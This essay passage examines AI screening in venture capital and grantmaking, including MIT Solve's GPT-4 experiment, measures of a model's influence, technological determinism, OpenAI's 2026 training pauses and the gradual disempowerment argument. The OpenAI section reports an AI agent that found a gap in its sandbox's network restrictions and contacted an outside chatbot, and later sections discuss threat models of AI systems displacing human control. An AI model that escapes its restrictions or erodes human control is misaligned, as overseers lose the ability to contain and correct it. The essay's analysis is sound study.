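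People had made GPT-4 strict, so this was not only deference to a machine. They prompted it to "let no solution not clearly meeting the criterion pass", and the researchers set the pass mark at a 75% probability because Solve wanted to reject more than half of all applications. Unaided screeners rejected only 32%. GPT-4's advice made screeners stricter, which also moved them closer to what the organisers had wanted.

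Screeners with AI advice were better at telling good applications from poor ones, according to separate ratings of the 48 applications by Solve's judges. For innovativeness, the applications that unaided screeners passed scored 0.15 points higher than the ones they failed. The gap was 0.37 points for screeners who saw only the AI's recommendation and 0.31 for those who also saw its reasons. The reasons therefore gave GPT-4 more influence without clearly improving the choices. With only 48 applications, a few unusual ones could have affected these results a lot, and the ratings are judges' opinions rather than measures of how the projects turned out.

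MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* warns that persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. The innovativeness ratings show little sign of this, though the judges, too, can underrate a very unconventional idea.

### The applications marked "fail"

In 2025, MIT Solve received more than 2,900 applications. It estimates that reading them all would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each. It used a tool that estimated each application's chance of passing and sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". The tool halved the screening time, and staff had to decide only on the applications marked "To Review".

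The tool reportedly passed 43% of applications, failed 16% and sent 41% to staff. If that split applies to the whole year, it failed about 460 applications. Solve probably rejected most of these without anyone reading them, because the tool was designed to make that reading unnecessary. The time saved doesn't show whether anyone read them. If every application took equally long to read, reading only those sent to staff would have saved 59% of the time, and reading the fails as well would have saved 43%.

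MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that staff audited a sample of 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed, and agreed with it on 70. Of the other ten, the tool had passed eight that staff failed and failed two that staff passed. On a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one of those two. They thought the other deserved to pass the screening but would not have reached the semi-finals.

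That is reassuring, but the sample was small. If it contained passes and fails in the same proportion as the tool's full results, about 22 of the 80 were fails, and one of those was wrong. At that rate, the tool would have wrongly rejected about 20 of the 460, but one error in 22 is also compatible with anywhere from almost none to about 100 wrong rejections.

In the "la Caixa" Foundation's biomedical programme, people read every application that the algorithm flags for rejection. Briefly reports that the algorithm flagged 122 in 2025 and the two human checkers put 46 of them (38%) back into the competition. Solve's error rate is probably much lower, because its tool sends doubtful cases to staff. Some of the 46 may also have been poor applications that the checkers were reluctant to drop. Still, without the checkers, all 46 would have been rejected.

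Solve is considering changing the tool's thresholds to reject more weak applications automatically, because its staff rejected between 59% and 73% of the review pile, depending on the subject of the challenge. Only 3% of the pile reached the semi-finals, and under 1% became finalists or winners. On the reported split, though, 3% is about 36 semi-finalists. Automatically rejecting the whole pile would have eliminated all of them, and Solve would have had no later results from which to discover this.

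The tool was also worse at explaining its rejections than at making them. In 53% of the applications that both staff and the tool rejected, staff found that at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong. They judged 63% of its longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. A supervisor who reads only the explanations would often be misled about why an application was rejected, even when the rejection was correct.

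### How a shortlist shapes the choice

Whoever draws up a shortlist can affect the result without voting, because the committee can only choose from that list. Suppose a committee always prefers the team with the most industry experience. If a model leaves out the four most experienced teams, that omission determines that the fifth gets the money, but the committee will sincerely believe that it chose the best team.

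Political scientists call this agenda control. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much power it gives a proposer when voters can only accept the proposal or fall back on an existing arrangement. Suppose most voters want a school budget of $10 million, but the budget drops to $6 million if they reject the board's proposal. If they dislike overspending and underspending equally, they will accept anything up to about $14 million, so a board that wants to spend as much as possible can get about $4 million more than they want. The board would have less power if the fallback were closer to $10 million.

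An investment committee is in a similar position when it has to invest its fund within a few years and the shortlist is mediocre. It can send the list back, but that takes time, and the next list will come from the same model. A committee that is free to invest nothing, or whose partners hear about many companies from other sources, depends much less on the list.

All of this can happen even if the model has no goal of its own. The school board exploits its position deliberately, whereas a screening model may just rate hardware companies a little too low every time. The effect on the three engineers with the battery design is the same. An accidental pattern could even last longer, because nobody has a reason to look for it.

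### Measuring a model's influence

Funders that want to show that people are in charge can point to how often staff overrule the model. A better measure of influence is the share of funded projects that would be different if another ranking replaced the model's, while the people, the budget and the rest of the process stayed the same:

influence = funded projects that would lose their funding under the replacement ranking ÷ all funded projects

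The two measures can differ widely, as in an invented example where three funds each receive 100 applications and back five companies. A panel of experienced investors produces the replacement ranking.

| Fund | How staff use the model | Share of its picks that staff turn down | Funded companies that would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read only its top 20 and fund five of them | 75% | 4 of 5 |
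| B | Fund its top five without reading them | 0% | 4 of 5 |
| C | Read all 100 and choose five, then find that the model had picked the same five | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The model influences Fund A's investments, even though the fund looks the most independent because its staff turn down 15 of the model's 20 picks. Only one of the five companies it funded is in the investors' top 20, so at least four would have lost their funding if staff had worked from that list instead. The model has as much influence at Fund B as at Fund A and none at Fund C, although neither B nor C ever overrules it.

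The answer depends on what replaces the model's ranking. Replacing it with a random one measures how much the ranking matters at all, and almost any competent ranking would score highly on that measure. To judge who steers technology, it is more useful to substitute the funder's earlier method of choosing, or a rival model it could have bought. People are also inconsistent, so some choices would change even if the same committee saw the same list twice. If one company in five changes for that reason, only about three of Fund A's four changes are due to the model.

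Solve's experiment allows a rough version of this calculation because it included a group without AI. Screeners who saw recommendations with reasons agreed with GPT-4 in 75% of cases, but that figure overstates GPT-4's influence, since screeners who never saw its advice agreed with it in 54% of cases. Combining the rows of the first table shows that the advice changed at least a fifth of all decisions. At least 23% of the passes that people would have given on their own became fails. The true figures could be higher, because changes in opposite directions within a row cancel out.

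These are only screening decisions. Many of the applications that went from pass to fail would have been rejected in a later round anyway, so GPT-4 would probably have had less influence on who finally got money than on who passed screening. To measure that influence, Solve would have had to show the judges both sets of semi-finalists.

### Are human screeners any better?

There is a good case that people are still deciding, because they write the criteria, set the thresholds, and can change or switch off the tool. Solve's requirement for a prototype excludes any idea that exists only on paper, whether a student or GPT-4 applies it. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. A rival who studies a widely used English-language system already has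 data and preliminary results, so a panel can reasonably call the rival's project more feasible. If panels keep doing that, even without an algorithm, the small language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before.

The human screening that a model replaces is often hurried, too. Four minutes per application leaves little time for reflection, and Stanford Impact Labs found that its human reviewers were short of time, often worked outside their expertise and interpreted the same scoring guide differently. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, with a 142% rise for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships. Without software, a funder with the same staff will have to give each application less attention.

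But a criterion like "good enough to deserve a reviewer's time" leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it. GPT-4 and Solve's screeners worked from the same five criteria, yet when GPT-4 failed an application on a matter of judgement, unaided people agreed only 24% of the time. The power to change the tool also depends on finding out when it is wrong, which is difficult if nobody reads the applications it rejects. In Solve's usual process, two people screened each application independently and discussed any disagreement, so an applicant misjudged by one of them had a second chance.

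People who can overrule a model sometimes improve its choices and sometimes make them worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that gave managers a job test's ratings of applicants but let them overrule it. Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner, which suggests that they were mostly adding their own mistakes. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. Because of a technical fault, some of the risk scores they saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had other information about each family, while the hiring managers may have had less to go on besides the test.

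Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found that NIH reviewers favoured grant applications related to their own work, but were also better at judging the quality of those applications. Excluding reviewers whose work was related to an application would have reduced bias but made funding decisions worse overall.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They found that people with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a problem for a funder that keeps a person in the process mainly as a safeguard, because the person is most likely to make the choices worse when the model is good.

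A good model can also make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Those who believed their AI was very accurate put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those who believed theirs was worse. In Solve's experiment, when GPT-4 gave reasons for failing an application on a factual criterion, screeners who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule the model. The extra reading may not have caused the disagreement, since a screener who already disagreed would also look for supporting evidence.

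None of these studies followed startups long enough to show whether people who override the machine find the rare, enormous successes, one of which could make up for many mistaken overrides.

### What the law asks of the person who approves

American law holds investment managers responsible for their decisions, however they reach them. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, managers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty, and these duties apply even to the many venture firms that are exempt from full registration. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, said in 2019 that the duty of care includes investigating an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. A partner who approved an investment based on a model's memo, without any reason to think the memo was accurate, might not meet that standard.

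But the law protects the client, which is the fund. The three engineers are not clients, so a firm owes them no duty to read their proposal. The firm could let a model reject 98% of applicants without breaching any duty, if this was a reasonable way to invest the fund's money. The SEC proposed rules in 2023 on conflicts of interest in advisers' and brokers' use of predictive technology, but withdrew them in 2025. The human sign-off that limited partners expect therefore goes beyond what the general law requires. European law is similar. It requires larger fund managers to investigate investments with due care, but doesn't require a person to choose which companies to investigate.

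The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on listed "high-risk" uses, including screening job applicants, judging whether an individual is creditworthy, and deciding who qualifies for public assistance benefits. Someone overseeing such a system must be able to overrule it and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. That tendency is very close to the problem in Solve's experiment. Choosing which companies to fund is not on the list, so a venture firm's model that rejects a thousand companies a week would not count as high-risk, though a bank's model that scores a self-employed electrician for a loan probably would.

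European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with some exceptions, such as explicit consent. A company has no such right, but its founders are people, and a model that scores their education and careers processes personal data. It is unsettled whether a rejected pitch affects a founder significantly enough for the right to apply. The case is stronger for a researcher whose next job depends on winning a personal fellowship.

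A decision can still fall under this law when a person formally approves it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman refused a bank loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a supplier that sells founder scores to venture firms could be making decisions about founders, even if a partner at each firm signs every rejection.

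## How far did people steer technology before machines advised them?

An investor who hands decisions to a model can lose only as much control over technology as they had. Some writers think investors never had much, because technology follows a course that nobody chooses. Others think governments and markets have changed its course many times. The two sides disagree about both the evidence and what counts as steering.

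### Two inventors in 1886

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical limits and economic incentives. The essay compares humanity to a stream flowing down a valley, not to a ship's captain. On this view, a company that built AI tools to assist workers instead of agents to replace them would only delay the agents' arrival.

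The essay's main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium with electricity. The essay adds that civilisations in the Americas and Eurasia developed farming and cities without contact with each other. Kelly (2010) had already used simultaneous invention to suggest that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

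This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Aluminium would still have become cheap if Hall had never worked on it. But both men were working on a problem that many people wanted solved, soon after generators had made electricity much cheaper. Funders can influence which problems attract so much interest. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out everything that nobody tried hard to invent. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that one person can steer technology much more than against the idea that a whole society can.

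Luke Drago, co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, makes a similar reply to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others even if they can't stop technology as a whole. *Water Above the Ocean*, another critique, largely agrees with Mechanize that technology shapes society, but points out that Mechanize's essay offers almost no argument for its other claim, that a highly automated world would be very good by default. Believing that a technology is inevitable may also help make it so, because people who believe this have little reason to argue about whether they want it. Dotson (2015) treats the belief as an obstacle to democratic choice.

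### Competition between countries

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives determinism a clearer mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Countries that adopt technologies useful in trade or war grow richer, win wars or attract imitators, while countries that refuse them fall behind. After enough time, the useful technologies are everywhere, whether or not most people wanted them. But Dafoe thinks competition is most powerful over long periods and large areas, and that politics and culture can matter a great deal in one country over a few years.

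How much freedom this leaves depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose ten countries have equal economies that grow by 2% a year, and one of them adopts a technology that raises its growth to 3%. After a century, its share of their combined economy would rise from 10% to only about 23%. The other nine could do without the technology for generations if they disliked it enough, but they would have much less choice if it let the tenth country invade them next year.

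### Seven early customers

The economist Brian Arthur showed that a technology can also beat its competitors more or less by accident. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. If slightly more of them happen to start on the left, the left becomes safer, and soon everyone drives there. A dog running into the road at the right moment could have changed the result.

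In Arthur's main model, two technologies compete for users who each choose one and keep it. Half the users naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology improves as more people use it, because its makers learn from experience. In the simplest case:

value to a user = the user's own liking for the technology + r × number of earlier users

Suppose everyone values their favourite at 10 and the other at 8, and r is 0.3. At first, people choose their favourites, and the lead moves back and forth like a running count of heads and tails. Once A is seven users ahead, its lead is worth 2.1 points, which outweighs the 2-point preference of people who favour B. From then on, everyone chooses A. On average, one technology gets this far ahead after 49 users, and each is equally likely to do so.

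The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose B would improve by 0.5 per user and A by 0.3. If the first seven users prefer A, the eighth will choose A even if they prefer B, and B will never get a user. After a hundred users, A is worth 38 to someone who naturally prefers B. If those hundred people had chosen B, B would have been worth 60 to that person.

A subsidy could prevent this, but it has to come early. In the first example, when A leads by seven users, someone who naturally prefers B will choose it with a subsidy of just over 0.1 points. When A leads by a hundred, the subsidy has to exceed 28 points. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily change the path, and that users' expectations about one another's choices can make the problem worse.

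Some people doubt that lock-in is common. A reference entry on FindLaw argues that it matters only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching to it wouldn't cost much. Even the best-known example, the claim that typists are stuck with an inferior keyboard in QWERTY, is disputed. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard to be poor. Arthur's model shows that lock-in to a worse technology is possible, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

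### Research follows profits

Daron Acemoglu's economics paper *Directed Technical Change* (2002) gives people more influence over technology. In its model, researchers work on what they expect to be most profitable, so anything that changes expected profits can change the direction of technology. Larger markets attract research because an invention has to be developed only once, however many people buy it. If a drug costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 per patient, a company would lose $800 million on a disease with one million patients and make $1 billion on a disease with ten million. A government that added $900 per patient for the rarer disease would make that drug profitable too. Prices can instead draw research toward scarce goods, because these are expensive and an invention that produces more of them can be very profitable.

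In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Joshua Linn tested how market size affects American drug development. They used changes in market size that came from the changing age of the population, which drug companies don't control. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs of that type rose by roughly 4%. As baby boomers reached middle age, companies did more research on the diseases of that age because demand had grown, without anyone deciding that they should.

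Companies that follow their customers can take technology in the wrong direction. A company that sells a polluting engine doesn't pay for the harm to other people's lungs, so it overinvests in such engines. It also has more experience with them, which makes improving them cheaper than starting on something clean. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu and three colleagues show that this can keep research on the dirty technology indefinitely. But if the clean technology is a good enough substitute, temporary taxes and subsidies can move research to it, and once it is ahead, that research will continue without them. The mechanism is close to Arthur's, and both imply that delay makes steering more expensive, but the paper is more hopeful about policy.

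### Solar panels, nuclear weapons and CFCs

Solar panels are a good test of how far people steered technology. Adjusted for inflation, a panel cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents by 2019. The price fell by about a fifth each time the total capacity ever produced doubled, much as in Arthur's model. Governments subsidized a lot of the early growth. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, funded by a surcharge on electricity customers. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attribute about 60% of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market.

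The direction of technology includes the order in which technologies arrive. Sunlight and silicon may have been bound to make solar power cheap eventually, as a determinist could argue, but it matters a lot whether that happens before or after another forty years of coal. Still, the German policy isn't evidence of precise control. Its supporters also hoped to build a German industry, but most of the manufacturing went to China. No government planned the whole path from American research to German demand to Chinese factories.

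Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because military competition should make restraint nearly impossible. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them. Many countries that could have built some relied on American protection instead, and inspectors can watch the few facilities that make the necessary uranium and plutonium. But this restraint began only after the weapons existed, and the nine include most of the strongest military powers. Competition strongly influenced which countries got the bomb, though deliberate policy probably kept many others from getting it.

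Restraint was much easier with CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out almost 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Manufacturers could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, so people didn't have to give up refrigerators. A country that gave up a much more useful technology with no good substitute would face far stronger pressure to cheat.

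### OpenAI stops and starts

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused part of its development. It announced a slowdown on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety.

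The next pause followed an incident on September 20, when an AI agent in a closed test environment found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI abandoned that training run for good, but ChatGPT and its other products stayed available. The company announced the pause on September 25. It promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It resumed on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

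OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Its competitor Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

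These decisions show that managers can stop very valuable work when they are worried enough, which is evidence against the strongest form of determinism, where nobody has a real choice. But the delays lasted only days or weeks, and OpenAI's pauses followed accidents that were already embarrassing the company. None of these cases shows that a company would permanently give up a model it could sell. A pause mainly changes how fast technology advances. It changes the direction only if something else progresses in the meantime, as safety methods might if the extra resources are sufficient.

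The decisions also weren't democratic. Asked about slowing AI, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and wanted to stay there. This is the pressure Dafoe describes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a joint pause with competitors in September, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult.

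### A limit that several companies could share

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could raise a limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats human control as a reason both to build AI and to limit it. The proposal directly addresses competition. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and a shared limit would spare cautious companies that disadvantage. But unlike the agreements on nuclear weapons, which had inspectors, the proposal does not specify who would check the first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out this omission and adds that the proposal also leaves out where that limit should be and what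 would happen to a company that broke it.

The companies would also need a way to measure AI's ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.3 in this example. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's own figures, though they help competitors see where it stands.

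Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) seriously doubts that a limit should be based on loss. Loss measures a model after it has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well, so loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan adds that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

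In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared publicly released models with the same perplexity and estimated that their general ability still rose roughly 52% as fast as that of the best publicly released models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

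The limit might therefore change the direction of AI research more than intended. Closing off one route to better models raises the reward for work on the other, as Acemoglu's theory predicts. That could do more harm than good if reinforcement learning is also where models pick up some of the behaviour that led to the pauses.

### What venture capital provides

"Human steering" can mean that individuals choose, that a society chooses through politics, or only that the results suit people. A few managers decided on OpenAI's pauses, while Germany's support for solar power was a political choice. When drug companies developed more medicines for an ageing population, the results suited many patients, although nobody had chosen the overall pattern.

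Venture capital lets individuals choose, but only a few of them, since most of its profits go to a very small group of investors. Even their influence is limited in the same way as Charles Hall's. A partner who turns down the three engineers with the battery design has little effect on batteries if another firm funds them the next week. The partner's decision matters much more if the other firms would also have turned them down, or if early money gives one design a lead that competitors can't close.

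Venture capital provides very little political choice. Voters don't approve investments, and most savers whose pension funds are limited partners have no say over which startups get their money. Politics mainly affects how much money venture firms have and the conditions under which they invest it. In 1979 the US Department of Labor clarified that pension funds could put some of their money into venture capital. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner report in *The Venture Capital Revolution* (2001) that new venture funds raised $424 million in 1978 and more than $4 billion in 1986, over half of the latter from pension funds. The clarification probably did more for American startups than any single investor's choice, but it didn't direct money to particular technologies. Governments can do that with grants, such as the energy grants that Howell studied.

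Venture capital often produces results that suit people, because a startup eventually has to sell something customers want. But customers who can spend more have more influence, and people who live next to a startup's factory may have none. Customers also exert this influence whether a person or a model chooses the startups. A model that predicted what customers want better than a human partner could choose startups that serve them better, while leaving the partner with nothing to decide.

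## Does algorithmic allocation bear out the gradual disempowerment argument?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. In its account, companies, governments and individuals would each hand work and decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better, until people's wishes had little effect on what happened. Nobody would have to plan this, and each AI system could be doing roughly what its owner asked.

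The paper covers culture and government as well as the economy, and its economic argument is mainly about wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers, so companies mostly make things for people, using human labor. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. The paper has only a few sentences on investment decisions. Evidence from venture capital and grants can therefore test only one route to disempowerment, and even if it ruled that route out, people could still be disempowered by losing their wages.

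### The argument applied to investment

For investment, the argument comes down to five premises:

1. The economy serves people partly because people make its decisions, including which projects get money.
2. AI takes over a growing share of those spending decisions.
3. Competition punishes firms that keep close human oversight, so firms delegate even when they would rather not.
4. As people decide less, the projects that get money drift away from what people want.
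5. The drift feeds on itself and becomes hard to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. If people own all of a $100 trillion economy and, a century later, own $500 trillion of a $10,000 trillion economy, they are five times as rich but own only 5% of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, suggested in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025) that people might live in luxury for a long time before some basic resource ran short and absolute disempowerment began.

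*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI or delegating to it for a while isn't enough. A venture firm that let a model choose its investments for five years and then returned those decisions to its partners would not meet this definition.

### Automated companies and their owners

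Critch (2021) gives an earlier version of the argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, with a story about automated companies called the "production web". Software that advises managers becomes so good that they let it run their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and utilities, until they need nothing from anyone else. People get plenty of cheap goods, so regulators find no harm to act on, and even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Eventually the companies use up the farmland and water that people need.

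Critch tells the story several times, changing who automates first, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if the person in front changes or someone wanders off. Stopping one company or correcting one AI system would therefore not be enough. By the same reasoning, one venture firm that refused to use AI would make little difference to which startups get money. But the companies in the story also have goals that nobody fully understands and that turn out to be wrong, so the disaster depends on faulty AI as well as on competition.

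Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), which Kulveit and colleagues cite, considers what happens if people legally own everything at the start. Millidge compares them to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had money and political power, but most of the new wealth went to industrialists. Much of the growth was in new companies, which existing owners struggled to identify and buy into. Owners also knew much less about a business than its managers did, and Millidge expects this gap to widen if the managers are AI systems that work faster than people and understand more.

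Small losses can add up as new industries replace the old economy. If this happens ten times and the existing owners capture 90% of the new wealth each time, they end up with 35% of the economy. If they capture 99% each time, they keep 90%, and if they capture half, they keep about 0.1%. Nobody knows which figure would apply. The industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were also people, so the historical example shows that one group of owners can lose out to another, but it doesn't show that people can lose out to machines.

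### Does it matter that the investors are people?

The studies of energy and medical research grants showed that funders' decisions affect which technologies get built. The first premise also requires that the results suit people better because people made the decisions.

There is little evidence of that for investors. Near the cutoff, the officials who ranked applicants for the energy grants couldn't tell which ones deserved the money, and French investors relied too much on founders' gender, location and degrees. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen raises a broader doubt by asking when people were ever in control. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* similarly objects that the argument depends on how well society serves people now and how well it corrects its mistakes.

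Kulveit and colleagues claim that the economy serves people fairly well, and that its need for human workers and customers is a large part of the reason. This argument is more convincing when applied to workers and customers than to investors. A startup that a model selected still has to sell something somebody wants, so most of the pressure to make useful things would remain if software replaced every venture partner but people kept their wages. Much of that pressure would disappear if people lost their wages, even if human partners still chose every startup.

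Human investors may matter more where customers exert no pressure, such as when a product harms people other than its customers. An investor can turn down a profitable gambling app out of distaste. No study seems to have measured how often investors do this. If they rarely do, people would lose little by replacing investors with a model that optimized only for profit.

### How far has delegation gone?

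AI now makes many of the rejections in venture capital but very few of the final decisions. AI companies such as Anthropic have delegated more to AI. Claude leads part of Anthropic's research, though people still seem to choose most of the questions.

Delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that deferring to AI isn't necessarily a problem, but becomes one if, for example, people end up with a false picture of the world or with value judgements that aren't really their own. A partner loses nothing by accepting a model's accurate count of a startup's customers. But if the partner turns down the three engineers with the battery design because a model invented a flaw in it, the partner has lost some control over the decision, even if they signed the rejection themselves.

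Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Neither figure seems to exist for venture capital, where surveys and payment records show which firms use AI but not how much they let it decide.

### Does competition punish human oversight?

Share trading fits the third premise well. A high-speed trading firm that asked a person to approve each trade would be too slow to compete. A venture deal usually takes weeks or months, so waiting for a human decision adds little delay. Limited partners also require a human sign-off before a fund commits their money, so a firm that removed people from the final decision would currently find it harder to raise its next fund.

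Funders face more pressure when they screen applications, but much of it comes from the workload. MIT Solve automated part of its screening to save time, even though it isn't trying to earn more than a rival fund.

Oversight would become more expensive if models were clearly better than people at choosing startups, because a committee that kept overruling them would probably reduce its fund's returns. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If that holds for venture capital, a partner who ignores AI will first lose deals to partners who use it, and only later, if ever, to a fund without partners.

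Even then, investors would be slow to leave venture firms that relied on people. Suppose a fund run by people backs 30 startups, each with a 5% chance of becoming a great success, and a fund run by a model backs 30, each with a 6% chance. The model's picks are a fifth more likely to succeed, but the human fund will have more great successes 32% of the time, and the two will tie 23% of the time. Limited partners would wait most of a decade for this result and still learn little from it about which fund picks better. No study seems to have shown a venture firm losing investors because it kept people in charge.

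The best support for the premise is theoretical. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that competition can lead firms to delegate more to shared algorithms than is good for them, although the loss is often small.

### Narrower choices and lost power

The best evidence for the fourth premise is Bonelli's finding that data systems shifted venture firms' investments toward familiar kinds of business. Language models may also tilt investment toward AI. Either tendency could change what gets built without anyone deciding to change it.

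But neither result shows that funding is moving away from what people want, since people often want a better version of something familiar. Crumling's results suggest that data systems may even help in one respect, because firms that adopted them backed more founders outside their usual regions and industries. Nobody seems to have tested the premise directly. A researcher could do so by asking patients, customers or voters which problems matter most to them, then checking whether firms that use models put more or less money into those problems.

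People are mostly responsible for the AI boom, even if it turns out to be a mistake. People negotiated the largest deals, and people pay for the products. The boom may seem to fit the argument better because AI companies now receive most venture money and spend much of it on computing, which resembles an extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In that case, almost all economic activity goes into AI operations, such as enormous computing facilities that serve no human purpose.

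Human investors can narrow the range of technologies they fund without any help from a model, as they did after the launch of cloud computing, so a narrow range isn't evidence that people have lost the power to change course. Suppose two firms have each put 80 of their last 100 investments into familiar software businesses. The partners at the first could start backing batteries right away, because they know people who can judge a design, battery founders still apply, and the fund has money left. At the second, the staff who understood batteries have left, the model removes battery companies before anyone sees them, and battery founders have stopped applying. The two portfolios look the same, but only the second firm has lost much of its power to choose. Even that firm could recover by hiring an engineer and changing the filter.

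### How hard would it be to go back?

The fifth premise needs a complete feedback loop, and nobody seems to have traced one in venture capital. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment more generally for including the feedback that worsens disempowerment but leaving out the feedback that would slow it, such as political resistance. Jedlička adds that these scenarios assume AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, although Europe, China and the United States already regulate it very differently.

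This is a good criticism of any claim that the process is inevitable, but Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people resist new technology than that resistance works. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but the mills kept using machines of that kind.

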